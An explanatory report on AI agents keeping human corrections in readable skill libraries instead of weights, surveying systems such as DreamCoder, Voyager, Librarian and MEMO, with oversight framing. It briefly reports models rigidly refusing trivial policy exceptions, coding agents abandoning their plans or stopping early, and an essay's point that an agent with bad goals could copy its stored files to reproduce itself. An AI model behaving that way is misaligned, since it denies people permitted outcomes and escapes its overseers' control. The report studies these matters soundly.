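# Storing feedback in code libraries that AI agents write for themselves

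## What it means to store feedback in a library instead of in weights

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that an AI agent keeps from one task to the next. The procedures can be code, written instructions or, in many cases, a mix of the two. When a person corrects the agent, someone (often the agent itself) can save the correction in the library as text or code. The alternative is to retrain the agent's neural network, which stores the correction as small changes to a very large number of weights, internal values that people cannot read directly. This matters for oversight because a correction that people can read may be easier to check, test and undo.

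Most of the research is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on or related to libraries that change over time, and 103 of them date from the first five months of 2026.

### Agents, weights and human ratings

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful.

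*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model as its core reasoning engine to complete multi-step tasks on its own. The agent runs in a loop in which the model receives an observation, such as an email or an error message, works out what to do, and takes an action, such as running a program. The result of the action is the next observation. Everything the model uses at a given moment has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

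Developers first train the model on a large body of text, which leaves facts and general habits in the weights. They then train it on human ratings. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

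$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. Further training shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, note in their review of how developers move agents' abilities out of the model. With either method, a rater's judgment reaches the model as slight changes to a great many weights, and there is no single place in the network where someone could go and look it up.

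For most products this happens between releases. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers freeze the weights, test the model and release it, then may later collect feedback and train a new version on it. A user who corrects such an agent therefore has no reason to expect its weights to reflect the correction the next day. *How we teach AI models* recommends writing down what the agent should remember, typically as rules or skills.

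### Skills, and the loop that writes them

Suppose an office agent sends payment reminders to customers with overdue invoices. It reminds a customer who is disputing an invoice, and its user replies that it must never do that. The reply is feedback, meaning any signal from a person or a grader about how well the agent behaved. The lasting requirement behind the reply is a preference.

To follow that preference next week, the agent needs it in a reusable form, commonly a skill, which is a saved procedure that the agent can use again. Zhou, Wang and colleagues write a skill as a triple, S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is a set of supporting resources such as scripts and templates, and C holds the conditions under which the skill applies. *SoK* (2026), a paper that sets out to systematize the field, adds criteria for when the procedure is finished. It also distinguishes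 skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as sending an email, a plan serves only one task, and an episodic memory is a stored observation. The office agent's skill would cover how to chase a late payment from start to finish and would include the email tool.

Many skills are folders containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and loads the full contents when a task calls for them, which *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) calls progressive disclosure. This keeps procedures for other tasks from filling up the context window. Retrieval, the step of choosing which stored skills to put before the agent on a given task, is hard in a large library. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) describes locating and using the relevant skills as a central bottleneck. Zhou, Wang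 and colleagues list one public platform with more than 700,000 skills.

Some authors use the word "skill" more broadly. Li's survey, for example, also counts adapters as skills. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained for a particular purpose. In this report, adapters count as weights, and a skill is always code, written instructions or both.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that maintains its own library in a five-step loop: observe, read, act, feedback, write. For the office agent, the loop would run roughly as follows.

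1. The agent receives a task, such as chasing invoice 4417.
2. A component called the router picks a stored skill. If nothing suitable exists, the system can write a new skill on the spot.
3. The language model carries out the skill's steps.
4. A judge marks the result. In *Memento-Skills* the judge is automatic and has a reference answer to compare against. In the office, the judge is the annoyed user.
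5. The system updates the library. After a success it only raises the skill's recorded success rate. After a failure it goes through the record of the run, identifies the skill most responsible, and edits that skill's files to add a safeguard or a different approach. If the skill's success rate has dropped too low over enough attempts, the system restructures the skill or writes a new one. It then makes up a test case, runs the changed skill on it, and restores the old version if the test fails.

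The next time an overdue invoice comes up, the router can retrieve the edited skill, and the agent behaves differently although nobody has touched the language model. *Memento-Skills* puts this in a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

M is the whole library, and the left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For each stored item c, the formula multiplies the chance μ that the router picks c by the chance p that the model takes action a given c, and adds up the results. The model fixes p, so learning can only happen by changing the contents of M or the router's choice μ. Suppose the router finds the edited reminder skill 90% of the time, and the model holds back the reminder in 98% of cases with that skill, against 20% given some other skill. The correction then works 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2 of the time, or about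 90%. In this made-up case, about four in five failures come from retrieval. Even if the model always followed the edited skill once the router found it, the correction would work only 92% of the time.

The loop works on tasks with known answers. It raised accuracy over a static version of the system by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A user's preference about disputed invoices has no answer key, so these gains are only indirect evidence about that kind of feedback. The language model's weights are frozen in *Memento-Skills*, but the router is a trained network with its own weights, so part of what the system has learned is still stored in weights.

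### Four places where the correction can live

The user's correction could go into the weights, into a raw memory of past conversations, into a written rule or into executable code.

| Place | Form of the correction | Who can read it | What makes it take effect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small shifts in many numbers, produced by training examples | Nobody, directly | The model uses its weights on every run | Train again, or try to edit the weights |
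| Raw memory | "12 May: user objected to the reminder sent to Harlow Ltd, which disputes invoice 4417" | Anyone with access to the memory store | Retrieval finds the entry, and the model draws the right lesson from it | Delete the entry |
| Written rule | "Never send a payment reminder to a customer who has disputed the invoice" | Anyone with access to the file | The rule is in the context window, and the model follows it | Delete or reword the line |
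| Executable code | A check inside the function send_reminder() | Anyone who can read code | The agent calls the function, and the computer runs the check | Edit the function or restore an older version |

To put the correction into the weights, developers would turn it into a training example. They would describe the situation (an overdue invoice, a dispute on file, a general instruction to chase late payers) and attach two responses, one that sends the reminder and one that holds it back and informs the user. They would mark the second response as better and train the model on the example, probably along with many variations. Zhou, Chai and colleagues write that abilities stored in weights are fast to use, since the model has nothing to look up, and generalize strongly across tasks. A model trained this way might also refrain from phoning the customer, even though nobody had mentioned phone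 calls.

According to the same review, changing even one fact in the weights risks side effects on other abilities, and it is difficult to trace why a model acted as it did when the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. One set of weights also serves millions of users, so a rule that suits this office would apply to every other business using the model, including those that do want to send reminders during a dispute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

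A raw memory keeps the most detail and takes up the most room. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges stored experience by how much it condenses the original record. The paper roughly estimates that notes on particular episodes are 5 to 20 times shorter than the full log, procedures 50 to 500 times shorter, and general rules at least 1,000 times shorter. In its example, an agent remembers 1,000 episodes of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of 500,000 tokens. Compressed into skills, they would take about 5,000 tokens, and as rules about 500. But compression may discard details that matter. The note about Harlow Ltd could record that the firm was disputing one invoice out of three, and the general rule in the table has lost that detail.

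A written rule affects an agent's behavior only if it reaches the context window and the model acts on it. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the user's instructions and the notes it wrote for itself based on the user's corrections. Anthropic's documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". According to *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), the main difference from learning in weights is that an ability that comes from a stored rule or skill lasts only as long as the agent keeps retrieving it.

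In code, the correction might look like this:

```python
def send_reminder(invoice):
    if invoice.disputed:
        return "Not sent: the customer disputes this invoice."
    send_email(invoice.customer, reminder_text(invoice))
```

Once the agent calls this function, the check runs regardless of what the model has concluded about the customer. But the check covers only this function, and an agent that also has a general email tool could use that tool to send the reminder without the check. For actions that must never happen, the Claude Code documentation recommends a hook, which is code outside the model that can block a command. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes hooks as deterministic and triggered by set events, so they do not depend on the model choosing to call them.

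People can also check stored code more directly than a plain-language lesson or an adapter. According to Li's survey, stored code often has a unit test, a short program that runs the function on a known case and compares the result with the expected one. Checks on a plain-language lesson are mostly indirect, and the only way to check an adapter is to watch how the model behaves. People can revise both code and text without retraining anything.

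### The case for libraries, in five premises

Learning is legible when its updates take a form that people can read, such as text or code. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that keep learning after release, argues that the risks from such agents are much more severe when their updates are inscrutable and can carry them arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. With stored text, a monitor can examine what the agent has retained as well as what it does, and operators can remove memories that have taken it too far from the tested version. The essay concedes that files are easy to copy, so an agent with bad goals could reproduce itself without anyone stealing the weights. Letta, a company with a commercial interest in agent memory, makes the more practical argument that people can delete stored text, compare two versions of it and roll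 back to an earlier one.

These are advantages of files. The larger claim, that files help people oversee the agent better, depends on five premises. If any one of them fails badly, the claim fails, however strong the others are. For example, a perfectly worded rule is useless if the agent ignores it.

1. **People can write the feedback down without losing its meaning.** The user's sentence leaves open whether a customer who disputes one invoice should still get reminders about two others. Whoever writes the rule has to settle that the way the user would.
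2. **What they write governs what the agent does.** The agent has to find the rule and act on it, and it has to send reminders through send_reminder() and not by some other route.
3. **A change reaches the tasks it should and no others.** If the agent also sends reminders by text message, the correction should apply there too. It should not stop the agent from emailing the same customer a receipt.
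4. **People can find faults and undo them before they do much harm.** Suppose the accounting system never clears the "disputed" mark once a dispute is over. The agent will then stop chasing money that the firm is owed, without any error message, until someone notices and traces the problem to the check or to the data behind it.
5. **The weights do not carry the important lessons out of sight.** The developer may meanwhile train the next model on ratings from thousands of offices, and those ratings may favor whatever gets invoices paid fastest. The new model could then put pressure on customers in ways that no file in the library mentions, while the rule about disputes stays exactly as the user wrote it.

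## How agents build code libraries from their own solutions

Most research on code libraries starts from an agent's own solutions rather than a person's corrections. In this approach, called library learning, the system solves some tasks, finds patterns that recur in the solutions, and saves them as named functions for later use. It needs an admission test to decide which functions to keep. What the test measures matters because people who later inspect the library see only the functions that passed it.

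### Compression as the admission test

The classic test is whether a new function makes the code as a whole shorter. Suppose an office agent has written ten small programs that all contain the same 12-symbol fragment, which looks up a customer's address and opens a message. (A symbol is a single function name, variable or number.) The ten copies take up 120 symbols. If the system saves the fragment as a function, the definition takes 14 symbols and each program's call takes 2, so the total falls to 14 + 10 × 2 = 34. If only one program contains the fragment, saving it increases the total from 12 symbols to 14 + 2 = 16, so the system rejects the function. With these sizes, a function shortens the code once two programs use it, because 24 symbols become 18.

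The general objective is to choose the library that minimizes its own size plus the size of all solutions rewritten with it:

$$L^* = \arg\min_L \Big[\, \text{size}(L) + \sum_{x} \text{size}(\rho_x \text{ rewritten with } L) \Big]$$

L is a library, x is a task, and ρₓ is the program that solves x. A larger library scores worse, which keeps the system from saving everything it has written. The sum over tasks rewards functions that replace a lot of code in many programs.

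Code fragments are seldom identical, so library learners look for abstractions, which are functions that replace several similar pieces of code by turning their differences into parameters. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three short programs that contain the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). All three fit the pattern 3 + a × b. With a function f(a, b) for that pattern, the expressions become f(2 + 4, 2), f(4, 3 + x) and f(x, 2 + 1). The looser pattern 3 + a also fits all three but captures less of the code in each, while the tighter pattern 3 + 4 × b captures more but fits only the second.

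Researchers often write the same objective in terms of probability. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, choose the library as follows:

$$L^* = \arg\max_L \; P(L) \prod_{x} \max_{\rho} \; P(x \mid \rho)\, P(\rho \mid L)$$

For each task, ρ ranges over equivalent ways of writing the solution. P(L) is the prior probability of the library, which is higher for small libraries. P(ρ | L) is the probability of the program given the functions in the library. In *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021) write this probability as a product with one factor below 1 for every function the program uses, so longer programs are less probable. P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program gives the right output on all the task's examples and 0 otherwise.

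Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums and gives back the compression objective, with size now measured in bits. If every symbol has a probability of 1/16, each one takes 4 bits, so a 12-symbol fragment takes 48 bits and a 2-symbol call takes 8. Only P(x | ρ) depends on what a program does when it runs, while the other factors are higher for shorter code.

Compression can also tie a function too closely to past cases. Wong and colleagues give the example of a program that draws a hexagon with sides 3 units long. A programmer would probably save a function with two parameters, the number of sides and their length. Compression may instead favor a function that fixes the length at 3, because that makes each call shorter. In the office, a library learned from customers who all had 30 days to pay could fix that period inside the reminder function. Wong and colleagues addressed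 this by using plain-language descriptions of the training tasks, such as "large six gon", reasoning that useful functions tend to correspond to words people already use. The descriptions led to better libraries in all three domains they tried.

### DreamCoder and Stitch

DreamCoder applied the compression test without a language model. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks, many of which consist of a handful of inputs and their correct outputs. It then repeats a three-phase cycle.

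1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network ranks the candidates, and the system tries them from the most likely to the least likely, keeping up to five working programs per task.
2. It looks for functions to save. Shared structure is often hidden, so the system rewrites each solution in many equivalent ways. In one example, a program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After the right rewriting, both contain the same fragment, which applies some operation to each item in a list. Programmers know this function as "map". The example allows about 10¹⁴ rewritings, and a compact data structure lets the system represent them all within minutes.
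3. It trains the neural network to search better. One or two hundred tasks are too few for that, so the system combines library functions at random to make practice problems, solves those, and trains on an equal mix of practice problems and real ones.

The functions build on each other. In list processing, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest item, and then used that to find the nth largest item. Finally, it sorted lists by finding the largest item, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

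DreamCoder's gains were large for the time. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after, with ten minutes per problem. In two domains where programs draw pictures or build block towers, it solved nearly all of the held-out tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that saved whole solutions instead of shared parts, and these solved fewer new tasks.

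The library accounts for only part of these results. The search network improved the system at every library depth that Ellis and colleagues examined, and what the network learned is stored in its weights. A person can therefore read every function in the library and still not know which ones the network will favor on the next task. The trained router in *Memento-Skills* raises the same difficulty.

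Finding good functions was also slow. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) proved that choosing the single best function is NP-complete even when programs are just flat lists of symbols, so no known method is fast in every case. Bowers and colleagues' tool, Stitch, is still fast on realistic collections of programs because it can rule out most candidates early.

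Stitch builds a function from the outside in, without rewriting the programs first. It starts with a pattern that has a hole in it, such as 3 + ?, and then fills the hole to get, for example, 3 + a × b. Filling a hole makes a pattern more specific, so the new pattern can match only where the old one did. No completed version can therefore save more than the total size of the code that the unfinished pattern matches. If the best function so far saves 50 symbols, and an unfinished pattern matches only 40 symbols of code, Stitch can drop that pattern and everything it could become without missing the best function.

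On DreamCoder's own benchmarks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, used about a hundredth of the memory and found libraries that usually compressed the programs at least as well. Bowers and colleagues then tried both systems on eight collections of 250 longer drawing and building programs. DreamCoder could not find any functions, even with hours to run and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions per collection in under 80 seconds and shrank programs it had not learned from by a factor of 2.55 to 11.57. Stitch was weaker at finding functions that take other functions as inputs, such as "map". A prototype that combined Stitch with one round of DreamCoder's rewriting found all five test functions of this kind in 51 minutes, compared with 63 hours for DreamCoder alone.

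Both systems score a function by the programs already written, and both discard functions that help with only one task. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people choose functions the same way. Sixty participants built patterns on a grid from basic shapes and could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one. In this group, compressing past solutions worked well, and the helpers people saved were about as good as those chosen by compression.

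The other half of the participants saw groups of four patterns that shared a hidden part. The helpers these people saved most often were more useful across the whole series than those chosen by compression or by two models based on GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The comparison pools the participants, so it is better evidence about the group than about any one person, and the patterns are far simpler than office work. The difference still matters for feedback because a user usually objects once, about one case, to change what happens in later cases, and a count of past uses gives such a correction almost no weight.

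### Libraries written by language models

DreamCoder and Stitch work in small, specialized programming languages, but a language model can write functions directly in a general-purpose one. The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, then wrote a program for it with the five most relevant stored functions in its prompt. The system ran the program, and GPT-4 revised the code using any error messages and messages from the game, such as a note that the agent was two planks short. A separate GPT-4 call used the task and the agent's state to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and wrote a critique if it had not. Once the program passed this check, the system added the function to the library, indexed by a description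 of what it does. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

The prompt contains a request for generic code and a note that later functions will build on it, but nothing in this loop measures compression. To test what the library contributed, Wang, Xie and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with and without the stored functions. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds, with successful runs in brackets.

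| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

In the original world, the library helped mainly with advanced tools. The agent needed 21 rounds to make iron tools with the library and 29 without it, and it made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without. It made stone tools slightly faster without the library. Each condition had only three runs, and the results varied widely between runs, so I trust the consistent direction more than the size of any one gap.

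Without the checker, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of items. But the checker sometimes failed to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. That kind of mistake only keeps a good function out of the library, while approving a failed attempt would add a faulty one. People can also do the checker's job. Voyager could not see the game, so people criticized its attempts at building a house and a portal, and it revised its code in response.

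*Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) adapts DreamCoder's cycle to a robot arm that moves objects around a table, with the language model GPT-3.5 replacing DreamCoder's search for functions. A person starts each cycle by providing a few demonstrations and hints about what to practice. Each demonstration includes an instruction, code that carries it out, and code that checks the result in a simulator. The model then invents variations, writes code to perform and check each one, and keeps the attempts that pass.

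Next, the system turns these examples into functions. It groups programs that differ only in their names and constants. A program that puts a red block in a blue bowl would be grouped with one that puts a green block in a yellow bowl. From each group, the model writes a function that takes the object and the destination as parameters. In another round, the model moves any code the new functions share into further functions. It also rewrites the person's demonstrations to use the new functions, and the system repeats the practice phase with them. If a task that used to work now fails, the system keeps the new function in the library and adds a rewritten example of the task to its memory to guide the model.

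The robot succeeded 86.6% of the time on instructions it had not seen, compared with 76.8% for the same language model with a fixed library and a growing list of demonstrations in its prompt. Tziafas and Kasaei also tested new combinations of tasks, where the full system succeeded in 88.1% of cases and a version that practiced but never wrote functions succeeded in 80.6%. A version that wrote functions straight from the demonstrations, without practicing, succeeded in only 51.3%, below the fixed library's 65.1%. With a single example of each task, the model tended to write one function per instruction, without generalizing. A user's correction is often a single example too, so an agent that turns it straight into a function may well do no better.

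### Rerunning old tasks to test new functions

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) added a more direct test for agents that use websites. Its method, Agent Skill Induction, tests a new function by putting it back into the task it came from. In one example, the agent opened a shop's marketing page, went to the customer reviews, searched them for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2.

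1. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts go no further.
2. The model writes functions from the recorded steps, here one that opens the reviews page and one that searches it for any term.
3. It rewrites the old sequence of actions so that it calls these functions.
4. It deletes any ordinary steps after the last function call. Otherwise the run would still end with the agent reporting "2", and it would look like a success even if both functions were broken.
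5. The system runs the shortened sequence on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there.
6. The system saves the functions it called if the judge considers the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every function call changed the web page.

With this method, the agent solved 40.4% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. The same model solved 32.7% without any learned skills and 36.3% with untested skills stored as text. New functions passed the test in only 15.6% of turns, while the text-based method added skills in 31.4%.

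A further comparison on the shopping tasks separates the effect of testing skills from the effect of using code. The agent solved 32.6% of the tasks with untested text skills. It solved 39.0% with skills that had passed the test as code before the model translated them into text, and 40.1% when it could call the tested functions directly. Most of the improvement came from testing, and calling the skills as code added only about one point. The skills still had to be written as code for this kind of test, because the system checks a skill by running it.

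Executable skills had a clearer advantage on long jobs. To change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent needed 4 steps with functions and 27 with text skills. But executable skills broke more easily. A function that sorted products through a drop-down menu didn't work on a real shopping site that used a sidebar, although the agent usually noticed and didn't use it. On a small set of map tasks on a real website, text skills scored slightly higher, at 100% against 93.3%.

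The test is also not fully independent, because Wang, Gandhi and colleagues used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act, write the functions and judge the result. WebArena has its own programs for checking answers, but the agent could not use them while learning. If the model misunderstood a task, it could make the same mistake when judging the function.

### How well coding agents build a shared library

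The examples so far involve short programs. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, asked whether coding agents could take a collection of separate programs and rewrite them around a shared library. Their benchmark is called MiniCode, and their own method is Librarian. They score a rewrite by

$$-\log p(L) - \sum_n \log p(\rho'_n \mid L)$$

provided that every rewritten program ρ′ passes at least as many tests as the original. If any program does worse, the cost is infinite. The probabilities come from a language model, so code that looks natural costs less than code that is short but cryptic.

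Librarian sorts programs into groups of three that seem to share some structure. For each group, a language model writes eight candidate rewrites, and Librarian keeps the best-scoring one that passes the tests. The table compares Librarian with general coding agents on solutions to programming-contest problems. A length of 1.00 means no compression.

| System | Length relative to the original | Tests passed |
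|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.53 | 90.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 84.4% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 0.83 | 74.2% |
| Codex with codex-mini | 0.87 | 82.0% |

The comparison is rough because the averages do not all cover the same number of collections. The codex-mini result also shows that a compression score can mislead. The score improved by 13%, even though the agent had apparently changed very little. In all eight collections, its programs had the same pass rate and number of branching paths as the originals, and slightly more tokens.

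Whole repositories were much harder. When Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet both planned and carried out the work on small repositories, the code became 2.5 to 9.1 times as long by the same measure, and in one case it did not run. With Sonnet 4, large repositories still grew by 22% to 115%, and some failed tests they had passed before. Some agents ignored their own plans or stopped early. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. These results come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do, but they do show that passing tests on separate programs is a different ability from organizing those programs well.

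Even in Librarian's libraries, 38% of the functions were used only once. Each library had about ten functions, which programs called about five times each on average. The method ranks complete rewrites, so a function that would fail the compression test by itself can enter the library alongside better ones. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that compression may not track reuse, and agents often leave stored functions unused. In a comparison of 19 pairs of rewrites, their score matched human preferences better than a plain token count did, but the four judges had all co-written the paper.

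### What the admission tests leave out

These systems rely on three criteria, often in combination.

| Criterion | Who applies it | What a new function has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter code | DreamCoder, Stitch, Librarian | Reduce the total size of the library and the programs |
| Task success | Lifelong Robot Library Learning, Agent Skill Induction, Librarian | Work when the system runs it on a task or a set of tests |
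| The model's own approval | Voyager, Agent Skill Induction | Convince a language model that the task is complete |

Suppose the office agent has two versions of its reminder function, and only one checks whether the customer disputes the invoice. The check adds symbols, so if none of the examples includes a disputed invoice, compression favors the version without it. Both versions succeed at reminding customers about overdue invoices, so a success test doesn't distinguish the safe version from the unsafe one. A model judging the results will probably approve both as well, unless someone has told it about disputes. None of the three criteria measures whether the code does what people want.

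Even after the user has objected and the agent has added the check to its email program, compression does not move the check into a library function. Turning code that is used only once into a function adds more code than it removes. The agent's program for sending reminders by text message therefore still lacks the check.

People can still express their wishes in these tests through the examples. In DreamCoder's formula, the examples affect P(x | ρ), the factor that depends on what the program does. If the user adds an example with a disputed invoice as the input and no message as the correct output, that factor drops to zero for every program that sends the reminder, however short the program is. Librarian's unit tests and the robot's success checks could include the same requirement, but only if someone writes it into them.

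## How a person's correction becomes a stored rule or function

None of the usual admission tests would add the dispute check to the library, so the user's objection has to be added another way. Usually, the agent's own language model turns the remark about one email into an instruction for future emails. A short remark leaves much of that instruction unspecified, so the model guesses the rest.

### From a remark to an entry

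Systems divide up the work differently, but they face much the same five decisions. For the disputed invoice, these would be:

1. Is this a correction? "You must never do that" is easy to recognize. If the user had only deleted a draft, the system would have to work out what the user objected to.
2. Should it last? The word "never" suggests that it should. "Not today, their accountant is away" would apply for one day.
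3. How general should the wording be? The user was talking about Harlow Ltd and invoice 4417. The stored rule should leave out both names and keep the dispute.
4. Where does it apply, and with what exceptions? The system has to decide about text messages, about Harlow's other invoices, and about what happens once the dispute is over.
5. How does it fit with existing entries? An older instruction to remind everyone who is two weeks late contradicts the new rule whenever a late customer disputes an invoice.

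Mistakes about wording and scope are easy to miss because the faulty rule still reads well.

| Stored rule | Fault | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not send Harlow Ltd a reminder about invoice 4417" | Too narrow | The agent sends a reminder to the next customer who disputes an invoice |
| "Do not email customers who have an open dispute" | Too broad | Harlow gets no receipts and no reminders about its two undisputed invoices |
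| "Never send a reminder about a disputed invoice" | Misses an exception | A customer disputes a $40 delivery charge on a $2,000 invoice and agrees to pay the rest, but the agent never asks for the $1,960 |

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a rule that can only apply to the input that produced it is too narrow for a reusable skill and belongs in the instructions for that task. The handbook also recommends running a revised skill on the case that failed, an earlier case and a new one. In the office, those could be Harlow's invoice, an ordinary overdue invoice and another customer's disputed invoice. The first rule in the table would fail this check, but the other two would pass.

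A rule that is too broad may be right where the user gave the feedback and wrong elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built four simulated users from characters in two television comedies and gave each 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave. Of the 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life, so an assistant that learned them all at work and applied them everywhere would get about a third wrong at home. In the experiments, storing memory in files helped agents choose the right behavior, but the agents also applied preferences outside the relevant context. *RLVF* (2024) had already found that the better that existing methods followed a piece of verbal feedback where it applied, the more they also followed it where it did not.

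An employee who read the third rule in the table would probably still ask for the $1,960. Language models may be less flexible. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that several developers' models refused to make exceptions to a policy far more often than 303 people did. The models refused almost as consistently when the breach was trivial, such as buying flour for one cent more than a friend's price limit. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but it is safer to write the exception into the rule.

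If the system leaves two contradictory entries in place, the result is hard to predict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested cases where users' stored preferences conflicted with what a skill required. Agents followed the skill in 28% to 97% of the runs with a clear outcome, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. If an office keeps "remind every late customer" in a skill and "never during a dispute" in the agent's memory, the agent could either send or withhold a reminder during a dispute.

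### Sorting remarks to a robot arm

Much of the detailed evidence comes from research on robots, whose mistakes a person can see and comment on at once. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, an early system for learning from such comments. DROC used GPT-4 to interpret each remark, decide what to remember and find it again later.

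Suppose the user asks the robot to put scissors in a closed drawer, and the robot starts by picking up the scissors. It has only one arm, so the user says, "You should open the drawer first." DROC classifies this as a correction to the plan and makes a new plan. While the robot is reaching for the handle, the user says, "Move a little bit to the right." DROC classifies this as a correction to the movement and rewrites the code for that step. If the next remark is "a bit more", it looks up the previous movement to work out what the user means.

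After a person corrects the robot, DROC has GPT-4 review the exchange and save whatever might help with similar tasks. This can be one of the robot's limits, a preference, or a number such as how far to pull a drawer. For a new task, DROC first looks for past tasks with a similar description and then compares images of the objects. The images help because two drawers can have the same description but different handles, which need different grasps.

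Zha and colleagues compared DROC with a version that saved old plans without drawing lessons from them. On new tasks that depended on a user's preference, DROC needed 0.5 corrections on average and the simpler version needed 1. On three other kinds of planning task, DROC needed between 0 and 0.67, while the simpler version needed between 1.33 and 1.5. Each scenario had only three trials. In the tests of movement corrections, three of the researchers played the users, and they presumably knew what kind of remark the system could use.

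DROC's entries also show how much guessing goes into a general rule. From a task about putting scissors away, it learned that the user wants stationery in the white drawer, and it applied this rule when clearing a table. The rule is sensible, but it would be wrong for a user who keeps pens on the desk. In another test, it learned that the white shelf was full, which is true only until someone takes a book off it.

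### Merging corrections from many people

DROC stores what it learns under each task's name. If many people correct the same robot, it can accumulate dozens of remarks about opening doors, some of them contradictory. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents MEMO, a system meant to solve this by merging remarks from different people and tasks into general advice and code.

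When someone interrupts the robot to correct it, MEMO uses a language model to rewrite the correction without details that matter only at that moment. If the user tells the robot to place its gripper at position (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to grab a handle, MEMO might store "move to the door handle". It labels the entry with the action, such as "open", and the objects, such as "toaster" and "door". It also extracts advice that applies to every task. After the complaint "you hit the table while you were moving", it might store an instruction to keep a safe height above the table.

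MEMO learns from successes as well. When the robot completes a step, the language model takes the code that worked, replaces fixed values with parameters, and saves the result as a template. Before each new step, MEMO searches for relevant entries by scoring how well their labels match the planned action and objects:

$$r(q, v) = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(q_{act}, v_{act}) + \lambda_2 \cos(q_{obj}, v_{obj})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

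Here q is the planned step, v is a stored entry, and cos measures how close two labels are in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights given to the action and the object. Suppose the robot is about to open an oven. A remark about opening a toaster might score 1.0 for the action and 0.6 for the object, and a remark about cleaning an oven might score 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, the toaster remark scores higher overall, 0.8 to 0.6. If objects count three times as much as actions, the cleaning remark scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7, although it is probably less useful. The language model reads the stored templates together with the corrections and writes new code for the situation, so the robot does not run the templates directly.

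MEMO merges feedback entries in the background. It groups entries with the same labels, and a language model condenses each group into fewer, more general entries. The model also receives the related code template and drops remarks that contradict it. Christie and colleagues reason that the template comes from code that worked, so good advice should agree with it.

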